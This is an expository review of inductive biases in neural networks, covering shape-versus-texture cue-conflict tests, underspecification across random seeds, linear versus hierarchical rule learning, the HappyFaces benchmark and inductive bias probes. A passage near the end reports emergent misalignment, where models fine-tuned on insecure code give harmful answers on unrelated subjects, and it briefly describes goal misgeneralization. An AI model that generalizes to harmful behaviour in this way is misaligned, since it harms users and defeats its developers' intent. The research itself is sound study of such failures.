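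A model's feature-level bias, when measured in context, also depends on how the prompt presents the objects. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude on a cue-conflict set of coloured toy objects. The models generally favoured shape over colour, more strongly with photographs than with written descriptions. In text, they tended to favour whichever feature the description mentioned first.

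### Limits of the protocol

The experimenter chooses two features with two values each and needs labels for both. If a network relies on a third feature, neither measure identifies it. The approach is easy to apply to data sets that already have such labels. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), for instance, trains on three of the four Waterbirds groups and adds the fourth at test time.

Every held-out example also has the same true label. A learner that tends to answer "fep" when unsure will score below 50% after cue-conflict training, even if it has no preference for shape. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by testing equal numbers of both conflicting combinations, the equivalent of green circles and purple diamonds.

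The original measurements come from LSTMs and small image networks, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not claim to know which properties of a learner determine either bias. Experiments with transformers suggest that pretraining matters a lot, so these measurements are a poor guide to current models.

### When each kind of generalization is useful

The protocol counts "dax" as correct for the green circle, but the training data do not determine the correct label. Rule-based generalization is useful when features combine freely and their meanings stay the same. For example, a system that has learned to recognize blond hair on women should recognize it on men too, and people who care about equal accuracy across groups will usually want the system to use a rule in this case.

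Relying on similarity is safer than relying on a rule when a category has many exceptions. The rule for the English past tense turns "go" into "goed", while a learner that remembers individual verbs can produce "went". Dasgupta and colleagues likewise argue that when data has many rare cases, a rule that fits the common ones may extend too far. Chan and colleagues add that similarity is useful when there are too few examples to establish a rule. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that rules are not enough for natural language, because people depart from them in many cases, and that tests of language models overemphasize them.

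*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with language models on a game in which players see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same concept. After seeing 16, for example, a player might accept powers of two or numbers close to 16. People switched flexibly between mathematical rules and closeness, and could generalize from a single number, while the language models relied more on rules and needed more examples.

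## Do cue-conflict images measure a preference for shape or texture?

Dasgupta and colleagues had to train new networks to measure a feature preference. A much better-known test needs no new training. It presents an existing network with pictures in which two features point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made such pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

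They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often a crowd of the same thing, such as many bottles side by side. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for images, trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. The score is

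shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks answered by texture more often than by shape.

### Answers that drop out

The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of images and the texture category for 48.4%. The other 39.9% are left out, so its score is 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. A network that chose shape for 1.2% of images and texture for 4.8% would score 20%, even though it identified neither cue in 94% of them.

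The score can also rise with little improvement in recognizing shape, if a network gives fewer texture answers. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then retrained its last layer to classify ImageNet photographs. It scored 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on the ImageNet labels throughout. It gave the shape answer only slightly more often than the other network (14.2% compared with 13.5%), but gave the texture answer much less often (29.8% compared with 48.2%).

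The shape score also depends on which answers are permitted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that, on average, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21% when all the ImageNet classes were available. When only the test's own categories counted, they named the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. These averages correspond to shape scores of 16% and 40%.

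### A trained network and a learner

The cue-conflict training set in the dax example balances its two features, so any preference must come from the learner. ImageNet isn't balanced this way. For example, many of its classes are dog breeds with similar shapes, and a network has to use texture to distinguish them. A low shape score may therefore reflect how useful texture was in training.

Changing the training data changes the score. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape score of 81%. Hermann and colleagues reached 62.2% without paintings by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping the photographs less severely and training for longer.

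Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on the conflict images themselves, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because a network can reach perfect accuracy on both tasks. On these images, AlexNet needed less data and less training time to learn the large letter (the shape) than the small one (the texture). This experiment measures how easily a network learns each feature when only that feature predicts the label, not which feature it uses when both do.

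In newer models that combine vision and language, the score may still change after training. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites earlier findings that these models favour shape more than their own image-processing components do, and that the wording of the prompt shifts this preference.

### More texture than shape in the picture

Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested whether this imbalance mattered by editing the images created by Geirhos and colleagues and showing them to the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The answer rates below are calculated from their published scores.

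| Change to the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

The unchanged network went from a strong texture preference to a strong shape preference. Wolff and Wolff expected shrinking to favor shape because halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but reduces its textured area to a quarter. The last row gives another reason to be careful with the score, which rose slightly even though the network recognized fewer shapes.

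A white background removes texture and makes the outline stand out, so it isn't neutral either. The 66.3% figure is therefore no better than 21.4% as a measure of the network's true preference.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background in steps. They compared a network's internal response to one image with its responses to an image of the same shape and an image of the same texture, rather than asking the network for a category. The image with the more similar response counted as the network's choice, so every trial counted. As the background faded, every model chose shape more often. The share of shape choices rose from 2% to slightly more than half for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and reached 70% to 80% for several vision transformers.

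Some of that preference for shape may come from overlap between images, because a ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly favoured shape. In a later experiment with unfamiliar objects in random positions, the untrained network was at chance and the trained one chose shape more often. But most models chose shape less often as the objects got larger, and some began to favour texture.

Removing the background does not always reverse the preference. In an earlier control by Geirhos and colleagues, which used texture-filled silhouettes on a white background, CNNs still favoured texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff point out that filled silhouettes lose the contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps.

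Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial pictures in which each class had two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. This setup is much closer to the dax training set. On new pairings of features, the networks tended to classify by whichever feature covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking, and at equal sizes the networks showed no general preference for colour, shape or texture. Features had less influence when they varied more within a class or looked more like another class's feature.

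### Icons, and textures that people cannot name

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection about the spread of texture and adds two more. First, the textures are not pure texture, since one made from chairs still contains pieces of chair shapes and the chairs' colours. Second, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

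Geirhos and colleagues had asked another group of people to ignore shape and report the texture, but they mostly failed to suppress their shape answers. This suggests that shape dominates for people on these images, although this group saw the same icons on the screen. Kim and colleagues offer another explanation. They asked people to name both categories in each image, and people identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. People are unlikely to choose a texture they can't identify, so the human score of 95.9% partly reflects how recognizable the two cues were.

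### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose removing the conflict by weakening one feature of ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or use a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and they remove colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

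The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
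| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most for every model and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them comes from training. The subject matter of the images also made a large difference. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

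Comparing columns is less reliable than comparing rows because the operations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly the same as the one used here left about 52% of the texture information. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. When they drew only the edges of an 8-by-8 shuffle over intact photographs, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with modern training fell to 55%. The full shuffle lowered it to 34%, and the edges alone produced most of that drop.

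Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the operations on a common scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate *J*, the spread between the 16 categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an operation is

damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images)

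One study used blur to weaken texture and a smooth warping of the image to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the 2025 conclusion, but the reason is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues matched the damage but also replaced shuffling with warping, which preserves most of a cat's local contours. Blur also removes some shape, and equal damage to hand-designed measurements may not mean equal damage to the features a network uses.

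### Preference and dependence

Even perfectly matched suppression would measure dependence, or how much a model needs a feature, and a model can prefer a feature without needing it. For example, one network might classify by texture whenever it can and use shape otherwise, while another does the opposite. Their shape scores on conflict images would be 0% and 100%, but both would still classify every photograph correctly if an experimenter completely removed either feature and left the other intact.

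Real networks can also learn to favour shape in a conflict without becoming more dependent on large-scale shape. Training on the repainted ImageNet photographs had raised the shape score to 81%, but in *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained this way lost about as much accuracy from shuffled patches as an ordinary network did.

A network can represent a feature that it doesn't follow when it classifies images, as with the birds in Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an AlexNet that favoured texture. These classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%.

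The original observation still holds for these particular images, which ImageNet-trained CNNs mostly classify by texture and people mostly classify by shape. The broader claim that CNNs inherently prefer texture does not hold, because changing either the training data or the background can reverse the result. Burgert and colleagues' claim about local shape won't be reliable until the operations it compares are better matched.

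### Measuring the strength of each cue

A choice between cues depends both on how strongly each is present and on how much the learner favours it. As a simple illustration, suppose that

odds of a shape answer = preference for shape × (strength of shape / strength of texture)

If the texture cue is four times as strong as the shape cue, a network with no preference chooses shape with odds of 1 to 4, so its shape score is 20%. A network that favours texture by 4 to 1 gets the same score when the cues are equally strong. An experimenter therefore has to match the strengths, or vary them and find where the network's answer switches. Either approach requires a way to measure strength that does not depend on which cue the network chooses.

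Kim and colleagues test each cue separately, using white outlines on black for shape and rearranged patches from inside an object for texture. They score a network by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's place in the network's list of guesses. Texture accounted for 49% of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the older conflict images. But the shape images show objects such as hourglasses, the texture images show objects such as strawberries, and the network never has to choose between shape and texture. The scores measure how well it recognizes each cue, which is only part of what determines a preference.

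*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) combines both kinds of test. In its experiments, six models received two slightly different cues to the same quantity, one in an image and one in words. Each model's errors with a single cue showed how reliable that cue was. An ideal observer weights independent cues in proportion to one over their average squared error, so a cue with twice the other's typical error should get a weight of 0.2. All six models gave the image more weight when its ideal weight was higher. Their average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The difference between a model's actual and ideal weights is a better measure of preference than the choice alone, because it accounts for how well the model can read each cue.

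*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the label, from its availability, which is the set of factors that make a model use it more than its predictivity justifies. Its experiments varied both in artificial training data and compared each trained model with an optimal classifier. Nonlinear models relied too heavily on the more available feature more often than linear models did, and greater depth strengthened this bias.

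## Which rule do models learn when the training data fit several?

Even when two cues are matched in strength, different networks may rely on different ones, since the random start of training can also affect which cue a network uses. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual in-distribution test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found this problem in models for images, text, medical records and genetics.

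Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the data favor a bad rule. In one collection of skin photographs, doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they judged cancerous. A model that uses the ink does better on those photographs than one that ignores it, so every well-trained model should learn to use it. When the problem is underspecified, the usual test gives no reason to prefer the bad rule to the good one, and retraining with a different random seed may produce the other.

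### Equal on one test, unequal on others

D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested the resulting models on strongly distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
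| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their scores on pixelated pictures were more than twenty times as spread out. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, 95% of such networks would fall between 15% and 24%. A network's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict where in that range it would score. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because that pattern relates models whose in-distribution accuracies differ by many points, and the accuracies of these networks hardly differed.

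Networks with similar average accuracy can also differ in their answers to individual pictures. The ObjectNet scores were almost as uniform as the ImageNet scores, yet two of the networks typically gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because two networks that are both wrong can easily be wrong in different ways.

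The problem also occurs without artificial distortions. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set.

These experiments show that the seed matters, but a pixelation score of 17% or 22% does not identify the rule a network follows. Identifying it requires a test on which each candidate rule gives a different answer.

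### Two ways to form a question

English yes-or-no questions are a good example. To form one from a statement, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A learner could get this right by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, the correct one in English).

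The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" If both rules give the same result for every training question, there is no way to tell from the data which rule is right.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 79 small transformers trained on such questions. The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them answered new ambiguous questions perfectly, but on sentences where the rules give different answers, they fell into two clusters, one mostly following the linear rule and the other mostly following the hierarchical rule.

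The published figures also give a rough estimate of how many models favoured each rule. Li and colleagues looked for an attention head (a component that determines which earlier words the model draws on) that concentrated on the main-clause auxiliary, and 59 models had one. About 76% of those 59, or roughly 45 models, favoured the hierarchical rule. These 45 made up 85% of all the models that favoured it, so the total was about 53 of the 79.

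Having such a head is only modest evidence that a model is hierarchical. About three quarters of the models with one were hierarchical, compared with two thirds of all the models and two fifths of those without one. The head also doesn't seem to cause the behaviour, since disabling it changed the average score by less than one percentage point.

### What an average leaves out

The average score over all runs is a natural summary of such an experiment but can mislead, as three invented sets of 100 runs show. A model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it never does.

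| | Runs scoring 0% | Runs scoring 50% | Runs scoring 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| All undecided | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Mixed | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

In the first row, no individual model behaves like the average. Each one either always applies the intended rule or never does, and the usual test will not show which kind a single training run has produced. In the second row, every model is unreliable in the same way. Feature-level bias, which Dasgupta and colleagues calculate from average accuracy after cue-conflict training, would be zero in all three rows.

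The quantity to measure is therefore the distribution of outcomes across runs, meaning how often the procedure produces each rule and how often it produces something in between. Estimating this distribution takes many runs. If 53 of 79 models are hierarchical, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 56% to 77%. If the true share is two thirds and there are only five runs, all five will be hierarchical roughly one time in seven, and the procedure will look perfectly consistent.

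A score near 50% from a single model is also ambiguous. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A model could fit the training data either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or by checking that the parentheses nested properly. Every test string was like "())(", which has equal numbers of each but does not nest properly, so a model that counts scores 0% and one that checks nesting scores 100%.

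Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%. Another 18 scored about 55% by following a rule rather than guessing. They gave nearly identical answers, calling a string balanced if it began with an opening parenthesis, and about 55% of the test strings began with a closing one. These models did not use this rule on ordinary strings, where it would have failed on half of the unbalanced ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

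Li and colleagues conclude that models follow rules categorically rather than by degrees. The question-formation results fit this description better than the parentheses results. Those three groups contain only 112 of the 270 models, and just three models followed the nesting rule perfectly.

### What moves the distribution

Besides their seeds, the parentheses models differed in settings such as depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which strongly affected the rule they learned. Of the 66 models that only counted, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. Weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers and nesting more common in models with two. All of these settings gave at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Whether a transformer prefers counting can therefore depend on small differences in design.

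Training data can change which rule a model prefers without resolving the ambiguity. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) combined the same question-formation task with a second task, in which the model only had to repeat a statement. These statements could include sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, where a clause interrupts the main clause. No training question contradicted the linear rule, regardless of which statements the model had to repeat.

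None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copying task had no interrupted sentences. When all the copied statements were interrupted sentences, the runs strongly favoured that rule. Qin and colleagues explain that predicting the next word in an interrupted sentence requires keeping track of which verb belongs to which noun, and a tree structure does this more efficiently than word order. A learner that has built this structure for copying can then use it for questions.

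When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended more on the seed. With 10% uninterrupted statements, some runs settled on one rule and some on the other. Others never settled, and their accuracy on the separating sentences swung up and down during training even though their in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving the model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in that accuracy from one save to the next. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has an average change of 60 points, and the rule it appears to follow depends on when training stops.

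In all the mixtures, stable runs ended at 0% or 100%, and intermediate scores came from unstable runs. An experimenter who tests each model only once, at the end of training, could easily mistake a model whose score is still fluctuating for one that has settled on a compromise.

### A rule that similarity argues against

Gray's transformers had to learn a rule that gives a one when three neighbouring cells contain an odd number of ones, so they could not have found the outcome hidden from them by similarity to the cases they saw.

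Suppose the hidden neighbourhood is 111, whose correct outcome is one. The seven visible neighbourhoods are at three distances from it:

| Cells that differ from 111 | Neighbourhoods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

Let each visible neighbourhood vote for its own outcome, with weight *w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃ depending on its distance. The net vote for the correct answer is

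3*w*₂ − 3*w*₁ − *w*₃

This cannot be positive if closer neighbourhoods count at least as much as more distant ones. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods that predict from similarity.

After 50 passes through the training data, small transformers had recovered the missing outcome in 8 of 80 runs, where success meant at least 70% accuracy on the hidden neighbourhood. All eight successes involved the same two neighbourhoods. Gray then trained new models for 220 passes on the other six, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The fair comparison is with the 60 shorter runs on the same six neighbourhoods, none of which succeeded. In the longer training, every run succeeded for four of the neighbourhoods, while three and four runs out of ten succeeded for the other two.

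This shows conclusively that a standard transformer can learn, on this task, a rule that no such vote could find. Even a single success would have been enough to show it.

The failed runs are better evidence of which rule the models tend to learn. Average accuracy on the hidden neighbourhood in the short runs was 10.6%. The eight successful runs each scored at least 70%, so the other 72 must have averaged at most about 4%. Guessing would have given about 50%. The models in those 72 runs nearly always gave the answer that similarity suggests, so that answer looks like the default, at least early in training.

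But the later switch to the correct answer isn't evidence of a preference for rules, because the models also trained on later steps, which determine the missing outcome.

Training on a single step removes that evidence, so the model's inductive bias determines which rule it learns. Gray tried this only with a more complicated rule, hiding 8 of its 32 entries. Ten runs averaged 63.1% accuracy on the hidden entries, almost the same as the 62.5% that a constant answer would get. The models showed no sign of extending the rule without evidence, but ten runs on one rule are limited support for a general claim about which rules transformers tend to learn.

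### Learning both readings

If two features always occur together in the labelled data, as in the version of Waterbirds without mismatched backgrounds, even the best learner cannot determine from those data which one the developer meant. HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, presents learners with this ambiguity. Its labelled photographs show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "SAD". A classifier trained on them could use either the facial expression or the word.

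Aligned AI proposed HappyFaces as a simplified test of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. An algorithm also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which pair a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words, rather than guess which feature is intended. A person could then choose between them by labelling a mismatched photograph. The task is harder when the share of mismatched photographs, called the mix rate, is low.

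A score on this task needs a suitable baseline. If half of the test photographs are mismatched, two classifiers that both read the word will be right about every word and half of the faces. Their average accuracy will be 75%, although they have learned only one of the two features.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method for such problems. Applied to the faces, ACE would work like this:

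1. Train two classifiers to give the recorded labels on the labelled photographs.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, compute how likely the classifiers are to disagree in each direction. If the first gives "happy" a probability of 70% and the second gives it 40%, the probability of "happy" then "sad" is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The reverse has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.
3. Select the photographs where disagreement is most likely, up to a fixed share of the batch.
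4. Adjust the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those photographs while still fitting the labelled ones. Return to step 2.

The share in step 3 should be no higher than the true mix rate, or the method will force the classifiers to disagree about photographs where face and word match. Two earlier methods make stronger assumptions. DivDis works best when the two features are independent in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT works best when they always conflict. Across six data sets with complete correlations, ACE with a share of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a share of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% or more but poorly at much lower rates.

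Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where a few training pictures do break the correlation. The classifiers received only bird labels.

| | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Worst group, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, share of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
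| ACE, share of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The last row is impressive because the method recovered a background classifier without background labels. Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which classifier to score on which feature, so a high score means that one of the two classifiers learned the intended reading. Unlike the question-formation results, these scores don't show which reading the network would have adopted on its own, and ACE is designed to push the classifiers away from a shared default.

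Disagreement also does not ensure that both readings are meaningful. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers can fit the labelled data and satisfy the method by disagreeing about some unrelated feature. The designers of HappyFaces gave it two obvious readings. A real data set may have many more, and two classifiers would miss most of them.

### Narrow and general lessons in fine-tuning

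Fine-tuned language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on coding requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "be harmful", because they include no requests on other subjects, just as the zero-shot set contains no circles.

Models often learn something closer to the general lesson and give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalize so broadly.

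*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, offers one possible mechanism. It divides a model's internal activity into a part that depends on the input and a part that is constant. If all the fine-tuning answers come from one narrow domain, shifting the constant part towards that domain's vocabulary lowers the loss on every example, so training tends to increase this shift. The shift then also affects inputs unrelated to the domain. The paper presents this as a motivating argument about domain vocabulary rather than harmfulness, but the same reasoning could apply to any trait that all the fine-tuning answers share.

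The outcome can depend on the starting point. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a language model saved at different stages of pretraining. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the change reversed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. This resembles the swings in the question-formation runs. A result from one saved version may not hold for the next, even if many fine-tuning runs on that version reproduce it.

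Small details of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Measuring the outcome is also harder here than in question formation, where the first word of the answer identifies the rule. A judge has to decide whether an open-ended answer is harmful, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of harmful answers can change substantially with the judge or threshold, even when the answers are identical. A model that has simply become less capable may also look misaligned. The benchmark therefore pairs each harmful fine-tuning set with a matched harmless one, and reports capability, coherence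 and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

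## Can a pretrained model's assumptions be read from how it adapts to small tasks?

An experimenter can look for a pretrained model's assumptions by fine-tuning copies of it on many small data sets and checking what their predictions have in common. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues call this procedure an inductive bias probe. They study networks that predict sequences, such as the successive positions of a planet, and ask whether these networks have acquired a world model, a representation of the underlying state that produces the sequence. They take the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that every learner must favour some functions over others. A network with a world model should therefore favour functions of the underlying state when it learns something new from a few examples.

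### The procedure

1. Postulate a state structure, which assigns every input to a state. In a board game, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board they lead to.
2. Generate a small data set in which the label depends only on the state. If the number of states is finite, give each state the label 0 or 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on this data set, and record its predictions for a fixed collection of other inputs.
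4. Repeat with new labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the data sets.

Accuracy can't be the score, because the data often leave the right answer open. Suppose an agent moves along a line with three positions, and a data set labels only sequences of moves that end at positions 1 and 2. Sequences that end at position 3 could have either label. But a learner that goes by position should give all of them the same one, whichever it picks. The probe measures this kind of consistency with two scores:

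same-state score (R-IB) = Pr( same prediction | same state )

different-state score (D-IB) = Pr( different predictions | different states )

The probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over data sets.

A line with two positions is enough for a worked case. The agent starts at position 1. The inputs "stay" and "right, left" end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2. The two positions can receive random labels in four ways, and each data set contains only the labelled examples "stay" and "right, stay". The table lists each learner's predictions for the four inputs in the order above. (The real probe scores only held-out inputs.)

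| Learner | Labels 0 and 0 | Labels 0 and 1 | Labels 1 and 0 | Labels 1 and 1 | Same-state score | Different-state score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Goes by number of moves | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Tosses a coin | varies | varies | varies | varies | 50% | 50% |

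The constant predictor gets a perfect same-state score without using the position, and only the different-state score shows this. The coin tosser has a low same-state score and a high different-state score. The learner that counts moves fits both training examples in every column, so its training accuracy would not show that it counts moves.

The ideal learner scores only 50% on different-state pairs, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, the constant predictor would presumably score 1 on same-state pairs and 0 on different-state pairs, and the coin tosser would score the reverse.

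### Comparison with an ideal learner

Orbits have no finite list of states, and two states can be more or less alike. The general version of the probe therefore measures how far apart a learner's predictions for two inputs are, on average over the data sets. In the orbit experiment, this amounts to

distance(*x*, *x*′) = average over data sets of (prediction for *x* − prediction for *x*′)²

The standard of comparison is an ideal learner that receives the true state instead of the raw sequence and fits a simple function of that state to the same data sets. Vafa and colleagues sort pairs of inputs by the ideal learner's distance and plot the fine-tuned model's average distance against it. If the model extrapolates like the ideal learner, the points fall along the diagonal. If the ideal learner's predictions for two orbits are nearly identical on every data set but the model's are far apart,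 the model separates states that are almost the same. With finitely many states and binary labels, the ideal learner has only two possible distances, one for pairs in the same state and one for pairs in different states, so the comparison reduces to the two scores above.

### A good predictor of orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the star and its planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

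The postulated state consisted of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because these determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. Each of the 100 tasks was to predict a different weighted sum of these quantities. The fine-tuned transformer's points lay far from the diagonal, because it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

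The comparison may have been unfair to the transformer because the ideal learner was given the planet's mass. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so it can hardly be inferred from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues found nearly the same result when they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motion of both bodies.

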